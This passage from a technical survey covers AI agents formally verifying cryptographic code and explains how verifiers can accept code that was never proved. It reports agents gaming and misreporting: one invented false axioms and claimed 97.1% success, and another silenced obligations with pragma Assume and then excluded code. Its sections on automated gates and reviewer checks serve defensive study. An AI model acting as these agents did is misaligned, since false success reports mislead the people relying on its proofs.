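The theorem states that if x < 2Q, the function finishes without a panic (Rust's term for a run-time failure) and replaces x with x mod Q. One can check this by hand. If x is at most Q − 1, the product x · R is at most 4,293,679,104, which is below 2^32, so the shift gives 0 and x doesn't change. If x is between Q and 2Q − 1, the product is between 4,294,969,272 and 8,588,648,376. This range is at least 2^32 and below 2 · 2^32, so the shift gives 1 and the code subtracts Q once. Lean's automation proves this theorem without help. Other functions in SymCrypt perform hundreds of such steps on 25 words at a time, and for those the agents had to split the code into pieces and prove each one.

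The theorems for SymCrypt cover functional correctness, the absence of panics, and termination. Termination can be hard to prove. For example, ML-KEM fills an array with pseudo-random numbers below 3329 by drawing 12-bit candidates from a hash function and discarding those that are too large, and it is not obvious that the hash function will ever produce enough suitable candidates. The proof relies on the function at the core of the hash being a permutation of its internal state, which means that applying it repeatedly must eventually return to the initial state. That state contains a long run of zeros, and zero is an acceptable candidate, so a few of these extremely long cycles are enough to fill the array. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in under an hour, following a published argument.

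#### Who wrote the specifications, and how much of the code ships

Agents helped translate the published standards into Lean specifications, which experts then reviewed. The core specifications have 2,827 lines. The Lean versions follow the standards almost line by line, so reviewers can compare them side by side. Ho and colleagues also ran the specifications on official examples and proved general facts about them, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A specification with a copying error would probably fail one of these checks.

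Agents wrote about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof for 16,680 lines of Rust. This is 7.5 lines of proof per line of code, somewhat more than the two to six lines in HACL*. The count excludes lemmas and definitions, which would add tens of thousands of lines.

Less than half of the Rust code, about 7,300 lines, belongs to SymCrypt itself and implements SHA-3, ML-KEM and the cipher AES with its GCM mode. Another 7,400 lines are experimental implementations, including the signature scheme ML-DSA and FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. The remaining 2,000 or so lines describe special processor instructions for the proof and never run in the product. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announced the release of complete proofs for SHA-3 and ML-KEM, whose code is in test builds of Windows.

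#### Cost and findings

Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying code from scratch costs an average of a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 per line, all 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000. The seL4 kernel cost $362 per line, but that figure includes the design, the code and years of expert labour. The SymCrypt estimate appears to count mainly model fees, since Ho and colleagues measure cost elsewhere by billed model usage.

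The paper gives no figure for the human time saved, because the tools and models kept changing during the project. Verifying one component of ML-KEM took about six months at the start. By the end, an agent took about a week to formalise, implement and verify another algorithm, and people took a few days to review it. Better models explain part of the speedup. Of three models tested on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 finished each one in a single session, and it was 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

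The proofs also exposed bugs, including one in FrodoKEM's code for comparing two arrays of 16-bit numbers, which should return 255 if the arrays are equal and 0 otherwise. The code sets a bit in a number `diff` for each bit position where any two corresponding entries differ. It then subtracts 1 using 32-bit arithmetic, shifts the result right by 8 places and keeps the lowest 8 bits. For equal arrays, `diff` is 0, the subtraction wraps around to 2^32 − 1, and the result is 255. But if the differences cover all 16 positions, `diff` is 65,535 and the result is also 255, so the code treats different arrays as equal. Shifting by 16 places fixes the error, because every number below 2^16 then becomes 0. FrodoKEM uses the comparison to detect invalid ciphertexts, and the bug could make FrodoKEM return a value that depends on the secret when it should not.

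Verification also uncovered a bug in the SHA-3 code that produced wrong output when a caller collected the output in several pieces of certain lengths. When the agent could not complete the proof for this case, it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. Microsoft's engineers found the same bug independently by comparing implementations on test inputs, so testing was enough to find it.

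The theorems do not cover timing. The engineers write the code in constant-time style and test the compiled programs for leaks. The theorems also leave out the interface through which C programs call the Rust code, and they assume that the Rust compiler works correctly.

### Philipp's collection in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK. AI agents wrote both the software and the proofs, and GNATprove proved 49,280 proof obligations. The software includes a cryptographic library, clients for TLS and the messaging system Matrix, a certificate authority, and implementations of SSH and IKEv2, the protocol that sets up connections in many private networks. The Matrix client runs without a general-purpose operating system. Philipp calls the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs proofs of concept.

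These totals include an 1,800-line hash map that a person wrote. It accounts for 5,039 obligations, and the agents' code accounts for the other 44,241.

#### What GNATprove established for each module

For most of the collection, the theorem is the absence of run-time errors. Only some parts have a proof of functional correctness:

| Module | Functional correctness | Only absence of run-time errors |
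|---|---|---|
| Hashes | SHA-2, SHA-3 | None |
| Encryption | AES | None |
| Elliptic curves | X25519 key exchange | Ed25519 signatures |
| Post-quantum algorithms | None | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS, LMS |
| Certificate authority | Parsing of certificates and web requests | Code that handles signatures |
| Protocols | None | TLS, Matrix, SSH, IKEv2 |
| Hash map written by a person | All of it | None |

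The LMS signatures also have a guarantee that the first signature made with a new key passes verification. Ho and colleagues proved functional correctness for their versions of ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM, so the two projects proved different properties of the same algorithms.

The number of obligations does not indicate how strong a theorem is either. The hash map has almost three obligations per line because its proof covers everything the code computes, while the TLS and Matrix client has about one for every four lines.

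The agents wrote the specifications from the published standards, and Philipp reviewed them. He also gave strategic hints and chose between the agents' proposals, but wrote no code or proofs for these modules. Two proof obligations were too hard for the SMT solvers, so an agent proved them in Isabelle. Tests against official examples and other programs checked some behavior that the proofs did not cover. For instance, connecting to OpenSSH exposed an error in the SSH code that no obligation covered.

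No protocol in the collection has a proof that it follows its standard or resists an attacker. Philipp tested part of the cryptographic code for timing leaks, but did not prove their absence. The proofs also do not cover the source of random numbers or the networking code.

#### One comparison behind the factor of 20 to 40

Philipp reports that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. The evidence is a single algorithm. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to implement FrodoKEM and prove the absence of run-time errors. Philipp spent about six hours supervising an agent on the same task:

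240 hours / 6 hours = 40

The lower figure of 20 allows for the time he spent on review and on the agent's instruction file for writing SPARK proofs.

Philipp calls this comparison illustrative. An experienced developer might have finished sooner, and another algorithm might have given a different ratio. The comparison also does not cover functional correctness, which Philipp did not try to prove for FrodoKEM. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of his supervision and €150 in model fees. He reports comparable effort per module for the remaining post-quantum algorithms and the protocols, but gives no hours for them.

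### AlphaProof Code: Signal's library as machine code

All the theorems so far concern source code. Google DeepMind instead verified machine code, compiled from libsignal for the 64-bit Arm architecture (AArch64). Libsignal implements the Signal protocol, and the team proved that the compiled code protects messages against an attacker. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AlphaProof Code* on 10 November, together with the Lean files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team added only minimal scaffolding around the code.

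The theorems cover two parts of the protocol. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. One part of such a ratchet works roughly like this. The two phones share a secret c₁. For message number i, they feed the current secret into a one-way function, here called KDF, which produces a key mᵢ for the message and a new secret:

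(cᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = KDF(cᵢ)

They then delete cᵢ. A thief who copies c₅ from a phone can compute m₅, m₆ and so on, but getting m₄ would require running the function backwards. This protection of earlier messages is called forward secrecy. To protect later messages, the phones regularly mix in new secrets that the thief does not have. This is called post-compromise security, and it works only if the thief has lost access to the phone.

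Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties for libsignal. They also proved that the handshake does not reveal its secret and that the parties can be sure whom they are talking to. These theorems are much stronger than functional correctness because they also cover the protocol's design.

#### How the proof reaches the machine code

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), one agent worked with human researchers to write specifications of Signal's security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. The project also needed a formal description of what each AArch64 instruction does to registers and memory. Other agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification.

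The proofs have about 6.5 million lines, more than 13 times as many as all of seL4's proofs and specifications in 2014. Tom's Hardware reports how they divide. About 1.2 million lines concern the mathematics of the protocol. The other 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry it out. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give the more cautious figure of over three million lines.)

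To accept the theorems, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. That is only 0.4% of the proof's length, but still a lot to review. SymCrypt's core specifications are about a ninth as long, although its verification relies on a compiler and a translator that DeepMind's approach avoids.

#### Four weeks, at an undisclosed cost

The project took four weeks. DeepMind carried it out for free and has not said what it cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The model fees for 6.5 million lines of proof could be substantial. Signal's own earlier verification work helped speed up the analysis, so a library that nobody had verified before would take longer.

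Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes Wired as reporting that the team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. Proofs for seL4 and SymCrypt did turn up bugs. To test whether this verification could have found any, DeepMind put back two old bugs, and the system proved both versions insecure.

#### What the theorems assume about cryptography

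The proofs do not cover the cryptographic primitives, the basic algorithms the protocol is built from. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that contracts and assumptions take their place. A contract might specify that a key-exchange function computes the right result, and an assumption might be that no attacker can feasibly undo it. If a bug in a primitive's code broke its contract, the theorems about Signal would no longer apply.

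CryptoProver's work on curve25519-dalek addresses this kind of gap, because Signal uses that library. However, the two results cannot be combined directly, because CryptoProver's theorem is about Rust source code and was proved in Verus, while DeepMind's is about machine code and was proved in Lean. To combine them, someone would have to show that both use the same contracts and that the compiler preserved the Rust code's behaviour.

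Some assumptions come from the protocol's design. The handshake protects the secrecy of messages against a future quantum computer, but its authentication still depends on conventional cryptography. An attacker with a quantum computer might therefore be able to impersonate someone without contradicting the theorems.

The result also covers only a build for Linux on AArch64. It does not certify the Signal app as a whole, every phone that runs it, or the other apps that use the protocol.

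### Was it the first verification of its kind?

DeepMind's Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Chaudhuri and DeepMind's Kohli make the broader claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of "a widely deployed protocol like this" by any method.

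The closest earlier work in F* is LibSignal*, a verified implementation of the Signal protocol that Protzenko, Beurdouche, Merigoux and Bhargavan published in 2019. They wrote it from scratch in Low* and compiled it for use in web applications. It shows that people could verify an implementation of Signal without AI. It does not contradict the narrower claim, because DeepMind verified the library that Signal already used rather than new code.

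According to Ho and colleagues, Signal uses libcrux, a library whose developers translate its Rust code into F* and prove the functional correctness of SHA-3, ML-KEM and part of ML-DSA. These proofs cover individual algorithms and do not establish what an attacker can learn from a conversation. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, likewise told ETV Bharat that earlier formal verification had focused on smaller portions of the code.

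Other researchers have worked on models of the protocol. *From Specs to Apps* (September 2026) covers verifying and monitoring models of Signal and WhatsApp. A theorem about a model applies to an app only if the app behaves like the model.

The narrower claim is therefore consistent with all this earlier work. Whether the broader one is true depends on what counts as verifying an implementation. As Philipp mentions, Amazon has long run continuous proofs on s2n, its implementation of TLS. TLS is at least as widely deployed as Signal's protocol, so the broader claim holds only if "like this" refers to the depth of the theorems.

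Lean's developers share DeepMind's interest in Signal. In June 2026, five months before the DeepMind paper, they presented Signal Shot, a public "moonshot" project to verify Signal.

### Comparing the four projects

None of the four projects measured how much human time agents save on a full verification, from specification to final proof. The best available estimates vary widely. Philipp's single comparison gives a factor of 20 to 40 for the weakest theorem. Lean's developers describe another project, in which Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a blockchain programming language. This took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is a factor of four or five. Sergey had to find new proof strategies himself, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

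The amount of specification people supplied probably explains much of the variation in speed. CryptoProver needed only minutes for `chacha20` because the specification was finished and the program was small. With SymCrypt, people spend days reviewing each new algorithm after the agent finishes. The table gives the main facts for each project.

| | CryptoProver | SymCrypt | SPARK collection | AlphaProof Code |
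|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | curve25519-dalek and the portable version of `chacha20`, in Rust | 16,680 lines of Rust, about 7,300 of them for SymCrypt proper | 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK, nearly all by agents | libsignal, compiled for AArch64 Linux |
| Theorem | Functional correctness | Functional correctness, no panics, termination | Absence of run-time errors; functional correctness for some modules | Forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication, handshake secrecy |
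| Specification | People wrote the public contracts; the agent wrote the internal lemmas | Experts and agents wrote it from standards; experts reviewed it | Agents wrote it from standards; Philipp reviewed it | People and agents wrote it; experts reviewed it |
| Proof size | 196 proof functions for curve25519-dalek | About 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof | 49,280 obligations, including 5,039 for human-written code | About 6.5 million lines, resting on 26,000 trusted lines |
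| Time | 11.4 hours; 15 minutes for `chacha20` | By the end, about a week per algorithm plus a few days of review | About 16 hours of supervision for three modules | Four weeks |
| Cost | $466.99; $4.14 for `chacha20` | A few dollars per line of Rust | €150 for the same three modules | Undisclosed |
| Main exclusions | Timing; facts in the trusted library; SIMD versions of `chacha20` | Timing; the interface to C; the Rust compiler | Security of the protocols; timing, which has only tests; random numbers and network access | Cryptographic primitives; the rest of the app; other builds |

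## How a verifier can accept code that was never proved

CryptoProver's finished proof of curve25519-dalek depends on 48 axioms, which Verus accepts without proof. Every verification language lets programmers assume a fact or exclude code from checking. A successful result therefore means that the code meets its specification if all the assumptions are true.

An assumption in the narrow sense is a statement that the verifier takes as true from one point in the code onward. It is written `assume` in Dafny and Verus and `pragma Assume` in SPARK. An axiom is a named, unproved statement that any proof in the project can cite. An unchecked function has a contract that callers may rely on, but the verifier never checks the function's body against it. Programmers mark such functions with `external_body` in Verus and exclude code with `SPARK_Mode => Off` in SPARK.

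Programmers need these features for legitimate work. The placeholders `admit()` in Verus, `sorry` in Lean and `Admitted` in Rocq mark unfinished proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems about production Rust code that were marked `sorry` until an AI prover called Aleph proved them. Other gaps are permanent because a verifier cannot prove what an operating system will do. Someone has to choose axioms that describe it, and Klaus and colleagues point out that this is a design decision rather than a search for a proof.

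The Heartbleed-style handler `Reply` shows how an assumption can make a false claim pass. Dafny rejected that method because nothing related the claimed payload length p to the length of the record. One extra line removes the error:

```
  var p := 256 * rec[1] + rec[2];
  assume {:axiom} 3 + p <= rec.Length;
```

With n for the length of the record, the obligation for the array access is now:

for all integers n, p and i: (n ≥ 19 and 0 ≤ i and i < p and p ≤ 65,535 and 3 + p ≤ n) implies 3 + i < n

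This is true, so Dafny accepts the method. But the compiled program does not check the assumption, and the 23-byte request that claims 16,000 bytes still makes the loop read past the end of the record. The assumption only excludes such requests from the proof. If the programmer had written `assert` instead of `assume`, Dafny would have tried to prove the line, failed, and rejected the method.

### Proofs that rested on invented axioms

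An early version of CryptoProver used such gaps even though its instructions forbade it. Sun and colleagues replaced every proof in curve25519-dalek with `admit()`, which left 1,178 obligations for the agent to prove. The agent was not supposed to change the specification, add axioms or break proofs in other modules. A program enforced the first rule, but the other two were only in the prompt.

After 24 runs and 52 hours, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library's verification conditions. Sun and colleagues then audited the whole library by hand and found that 11 proofs depended on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of which were false for some inputs. Another 5 proofs passed in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. The agent had relied on Verus's output for the module it was working on, and that output showed neither problem.

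The worst of the invented axioms concerned `compress`, the function that encodes a curve point as bytes. It had no preconditions and amounted to this:

for all points Q and byte strings s: s = compress(Q)

If s and t are two different strings, the axiom gives s = compress(Q) and t = compress(Q), so s = t, which is a contradiction. Any claim follows from a contradiction, including the claim that wrong code is correct. All 11 axioms had a similar flaw, because each made a claim about an output without relating that output to the inputs. In one run, the agent closed three remaining obligations in half an hour by writing axioms of this kind in a neighbouring file and citing them.

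Sun and colleagues attribute the inventions to long sessions. Every one they could trace came from a session where the agent kept rereading its own growing record, which they believe degraded its work. They do not think the model lacked ability, since the same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in fresh sessions for $45. However, the corrected versions also tied each output to its inputs, so the later success doesn't show how much the fresh sessions contributed. An earlier attempt to prove the 11 axioms as originally written had failed on all of them, but 10 were false and so could not have been proved.

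The rule against changing the specification held in all 451 rounds of the campaign, but it could hardly fail because the program rejected any round that broke it. The agent's behavior under the two unenforced rules is more informative. It broke both, and clear instructions in the prompt did not stop it from adding axioms and then reporting success.

### Eight checks on an agent's work

Sun and colleagues responded with eight automatic checks, which they call gates. The program that controls the agent runs them after every round and accepts a proof only if it passes Verus and all the gates, regardless of what the agent reports.

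| Gate | What it protects | When it rejects a round |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-drift | The claim | The module's contracts or specification functions differ from the copy saved at the start |
| Frozen-edit | The trusted library, the definitions and finished modules | The agent changed a file that people had locked |
| Axiom-drift | The list of axioms | A new axiom has appeared |
| Forbidden-construct | The rule that every obligation needs a proof | The number of `assume` statements or unchecked functions has risen |
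| Admit-count | The count of remaining work | The number of `admit()` placeholders has not fallen |
| Sibling-Verus | The rest of the library | A file that the agent edited, or the module's wider area, no longer verifies |
| Tooling-drift | The checking process | The agent changed the verifier's settings, the control program or its tools |
| Git-recovery | The experiment | The agent read source code from the project's version history |

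Three of the gates compare simple quantities before and after a round. Write a for the number of `admit()` placeholders (not counting permitted axioms), A for the set of axiom names, and c for the number of `assume` statements and unchecked functions. A round passes only if

a(after) < a(before), and A(after) ⊆ A(start), and c(after) ≤ c(before)

All three conditions are necessary. If the agent replaced an `admit()` with an `assume`, a would fall and A would stay the same, but c would rise. If it moved the gap into a new axiom, a would fall and c would stay the same, but A would grow. The check compares axioms only by name, so it would not detect a change to the statement of an existing axiom. In the main experiments, the frozen-edit gate covered this case because people had locked the files that contain the axioms.

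A proof copied from the project's history is as valid as a new one, so the git-recovery gate does not matter to someone who receives the certificate. It matters to the experiment because a copied proof would not show that the agent can write proofs. When Sun and colleagues ran the same model as a plain coding agent without the gates, the logs recorded 38 attempts to look into the project's history, all of which the isolated environment blocked.

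The sibling-Verus gate reduces but does not remove the risk that proofs pass separately but fail together. When Verus checks a lemma, it uses only the statements of the other lemmas that the proof cites. Two lemmas can therefore cite each other and each pass on its own, even if together they prove nothing. This happened when Sun and colleagues divided a file of 23 lemmas among parallel workers. The workers proved 11 separately, but the merged file failed because some proofs cited each other in a circle, with nothing to show that the recursion ends. Verus detects such circles only when it checks the lemmas together, so Sun and colleagues base final acceptance on a check of the whole library.

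The gates cover only the evasions that Sun and colleagues anticipated, and they acknowledge that an agent might find another.

### Why SPARK's exclusions need human review

Philipp saw similar behaviour in his SPARK collection. In the first version of the ML-KEM code, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it silenced them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and added a rule to the agent's instruction file that forbids using `pragma Assume` to silence an obligation that fails because of weak code or contracts. The agent stopped doing so, but then excluded code from proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

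Philipp decided not to ban all exclusions, because some are necessary. The collection gets random numbers from Linux and sends data through network sockets, and SPARK cannot model either. The code for both is therefore in packages that GNATprove does not analyse. GNATprove checks that calls to these packages comply with their contracts, but not that the packages' own code fulfils them. If a socket function can return 2,000 bytes but its contract specifies at most 1,024, a caller with a complete proof may still write outside its buffer.

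Philipp therefore relies on the instruction file and human review to keep exclusions to the places that need them. A count like CryptoProver's would be less drastic than a ban, since it allows existing exclusions and rejects new ones. But it needs a starting point that people have already approved. CryptoProver began with a finished library, whereas Philipp's agents wrote nearly all their code from scratch, so a person would still have had to approve each exclusion once.

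### Listing what a Lean proof assumes

Reviewing assumptions is easier in Lean because gaps in a proof appear as axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a named theorem depends on, even indirectly. According to Lean's reference manual, the list should contain only three built-in axioms, which are a standard part of the logic. If the theorem's proof, or any proof it depends on, is unfinished, the list also includes `sorryAx`. Lean's editor marks proved theorems with blue ticks, but these are weaker evidence because they appear even when a lemma the theorem cites is unfinished.

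Some recent projects include this check. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of 1,325 theorems about 1,007 programming problems. A recheck of all the proofs in a clean copy of the project found no axioms beyond the standard three. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that freezes the theorem statement before the model starts. The system then uses comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, to reject files that contain `sorry` or an axiom outside an approved list.

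Lean can settle a long calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom, and its automation for bit-level arithmetic does this. Since version 4.29, each such calculation adds its own axiom to the proof's list of axioms. External checkers cannot repeat the calculation because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so a recipient who accepts the axiom has to trust the compiler. Anyone who wants an independent check has to ask for a proof that doesn't rely on running compiled code.

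### Bugs in solvers and kernels

Even when the list of assumptions has no problems, the verifier may have a soundness bug. This risk is harder to contain in tools that rely on SMT solvers, which by default produce no proof to recheck. For example, TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver that many verifiers use. TBTL found the bug while testing its verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which prove facts without revealing the data behind them. It warned that the bug could invalidate proofs about such programs, and it contributed the fix.

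Using several solvers does not reduce this risk if the verifier needs only one of them to succeed. GNATprove can try cvc5, Z3 and others on the same obligation, and counts it as proved when any of them succeeds. Each extra solver lets GNATprove prove more, but also adds code that has to be correct.

With a proof assistant, a recipient can instead require several kernels to accept the same proof, so a false proof has to exploit a bug in each one. In July 2026, an AI-assisted false proof exploited a bug in each of several kernels.

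#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

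The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to auxiliary types that the kernel generates for some user-defined data types. If a parameter did not occur in a type's fields, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A proof could put an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction. Nanoda checked that expression, but it had a separate bug in how it verified another kind of expression. The proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda accepted where the official kernel would ignore it.

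Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. Someone else had reported the bug in nanoda shortly before, and its developer had already fixed it. A recipient who used the current version of nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof even before Lean was fixed.

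Independent kernels help less if they share code or design. Lean4Lean, the kernel that Carneiro partly verified, had the same bug as the official kernel because it ports that kernel's handling of these data types. Nanoda did not have the bug because its developer had written his own check at that spot.

In a talk that April, de Moura had called the kernel the one thing that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning cannot fake. The Collatz proof is a counterexample, at least for that version of the kernel. An ordinary proof would not trigger the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes what users write catches the invalid expression. An author has to bypass that part with a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. The bug is mainly a danger when the author is trying to get a proof accepted by any means. Lean's manual tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written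 proofs as if they came from such an author.

#### Other bugs, and which checks catch them

AI systems helped find several more bugs in Lean that summer. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel corrupt the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* lists the fix and notes that the bug does not affect comparator, which runs the kernel separately from the submitted code. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists another kernel bug, besides the Collatz one, that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* reports fixes for three more soundness issues, which testers had found with AI.

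Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The company found the bug responsible, in a function that extracts parts of a text, while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0.

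These reports do not show that Lean is less reliable than other proof assistants. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz episode, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look, and AI has made looking easier. The Lean Kernel Arena helps users choose a kernel for rechecking by running the available checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranking them first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

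### What to check before relying on a certificate

A recipient can catch the problems described above with a few checks, most of which a program can run:

1. Take the code, specification and proof into a clean copy on a machine that the author does not control, and run the verifier there. Use your own settings and a current version, and look up its known soundness bugs.
2. Compare the code with the code you intend to use, and compare the specification with the version that people approved. Include every definition that the specification mentions, since a changed definition can weaken a contract whose text stays the same.
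3. List every assumption, axiom, placeholder and unchecked function. In Lean, run `#print axioms` on each main theorem. In Verus, search for `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and names that begin with `axiom_`. In SPARK, search for `pragma Assume` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`.
4. Ask for a reason for each entry on that list, and reject unfinished proofs. Examine axioms that make claims about an output without mentioning the inputs it depends on.
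5. Verify the whole project together. Separate successes for each module are not enough.
6. For a Lean proof from an untrusted author, including an AI agent, run comparator with a second, independently written kernel. The second kernel is optional, as Lean's *Comparator* page explains, so you have to install it and switch it on. Keep both kernels up to date.

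## Whether the specification says what security requires

The checks in the previous section establish that the code meets the specification that people approved. But people can approve a specification that requires too little, and then the proof is valid even though the code is wrong. A verifier cannot detect this because it only compares the code with the specification.

### Three questions about an accepted proof

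Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The predicate `MaxCorrect` should define the right answer, but it only demands a result of at least 0. The proof obligation is therefore

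for all non-empty lists nums: 0 ≥ 0

Dafny accepts the method because it satisfies the specification, even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] instead of 7. A specification that wrong code can satisfy in this way is called vacuous.

If the programmer had defined `MaxCorrect` correctly but left out the `ensures` line, Dafny would again accept the method, because nothing would require the method to satisfy the definition.

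Assessing a "verified" program involves checking whether the verifier accepted it, whether the proof concerns a specification of what the program should compute, and whether that specification captures the requirement. Vempaty and colleagues found that many evaluations of AI-written proofs check only whether the verifier accepted the program.

### Accepted programs with no postcondition

To see how far the answers can diverge, Vempaty and colleagues repeated a method from 2025 in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in the benchmark HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification. Two other benchmarks gave similar results:

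| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | About 11% | 2.3% |

Dafny still proved some properties of the programs without postconditions, such as that they terminate and never access a list out of bounds. That may be enough for someone concerned only with memory errors, but it does not show that the programs return the right results. Of the HumanEval programs, 1,270 passed a stricter version of the benchmark's tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted did not.

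The format of the prompt probably caused much of this. The prompt came from the 2025 method, and its example was a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program with test lines. For `Max`, such lines would be:

```
var m := Max([5, 3, 7]);
expect m == 7;
```

Dafny assumes an `expect` line holds during verification and checks it only when the program runs, so these lines are tests rather than theorems. The model copied the format. Vempaty and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, but they did not isolate the effect of the prompt, and it may not be the whole explanation. In their own system, VCG, one agent writes a specification and another writes the code. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted did not refer to that specification.

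They therefore added a check to VCG that takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. The check accepts a method only if at least one postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification. This test is crude because it rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, which fully specifies a method that doubles a number, and accepts a predicate defined simply as `true`. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of HumanEval programs with a meaningful specification, which could be as high as 5.3%, the share with any postcondition.

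### When the proof does concern a specification

With the check in place, every verified component from VCG refers to its specification. Vempaty and colleagues had VCG write Rust programs for two benchmarks and ran the fully verified ones on hidden tests. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests, so the percentages do not directly measure how often the specification was at fault.

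Hidden tests also miss weak specifications when the code is correct. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs do not establish it. If a later change to the code introduces an error, the proof may still succeed.

### Errors in specifications that people wrote

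People make such mistakes too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a reference specification written by a person. A model first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. Then it writes code and proves that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

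In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer coding agents on CLEVER and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. Four problems were also impossible because of other defects, and two of the four depended on open conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture.

Most of the errors, 48 of the 80, came from expressing the requirement in Lean rather than from misunderstanding it. In 15 problems the author had written "and" where the meaning required "if … then". Take the requirement that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. The correct and incorrect versions are:

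- correct: nums ≠ [] → IsMax(nums, result)
- incorrect: nums ≠ [] ∧ IsMax(nums, result)

For an empty list, the correct version allows any result, while the incorrect one is false whatever the program returns. No program can satisfy the incorrect version for every input, so a proof attempt would expose the error.

Errors that weaken a specification are harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 proved its code correct against 34 of the faulty references, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi K2.5 against 24. Sosso and colleagues found that attempts to prove code correct revealed only about half of the faulty references, while comparing two specifications of the same problem revealed most of them.

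#### Scoring by equivalence to a reference

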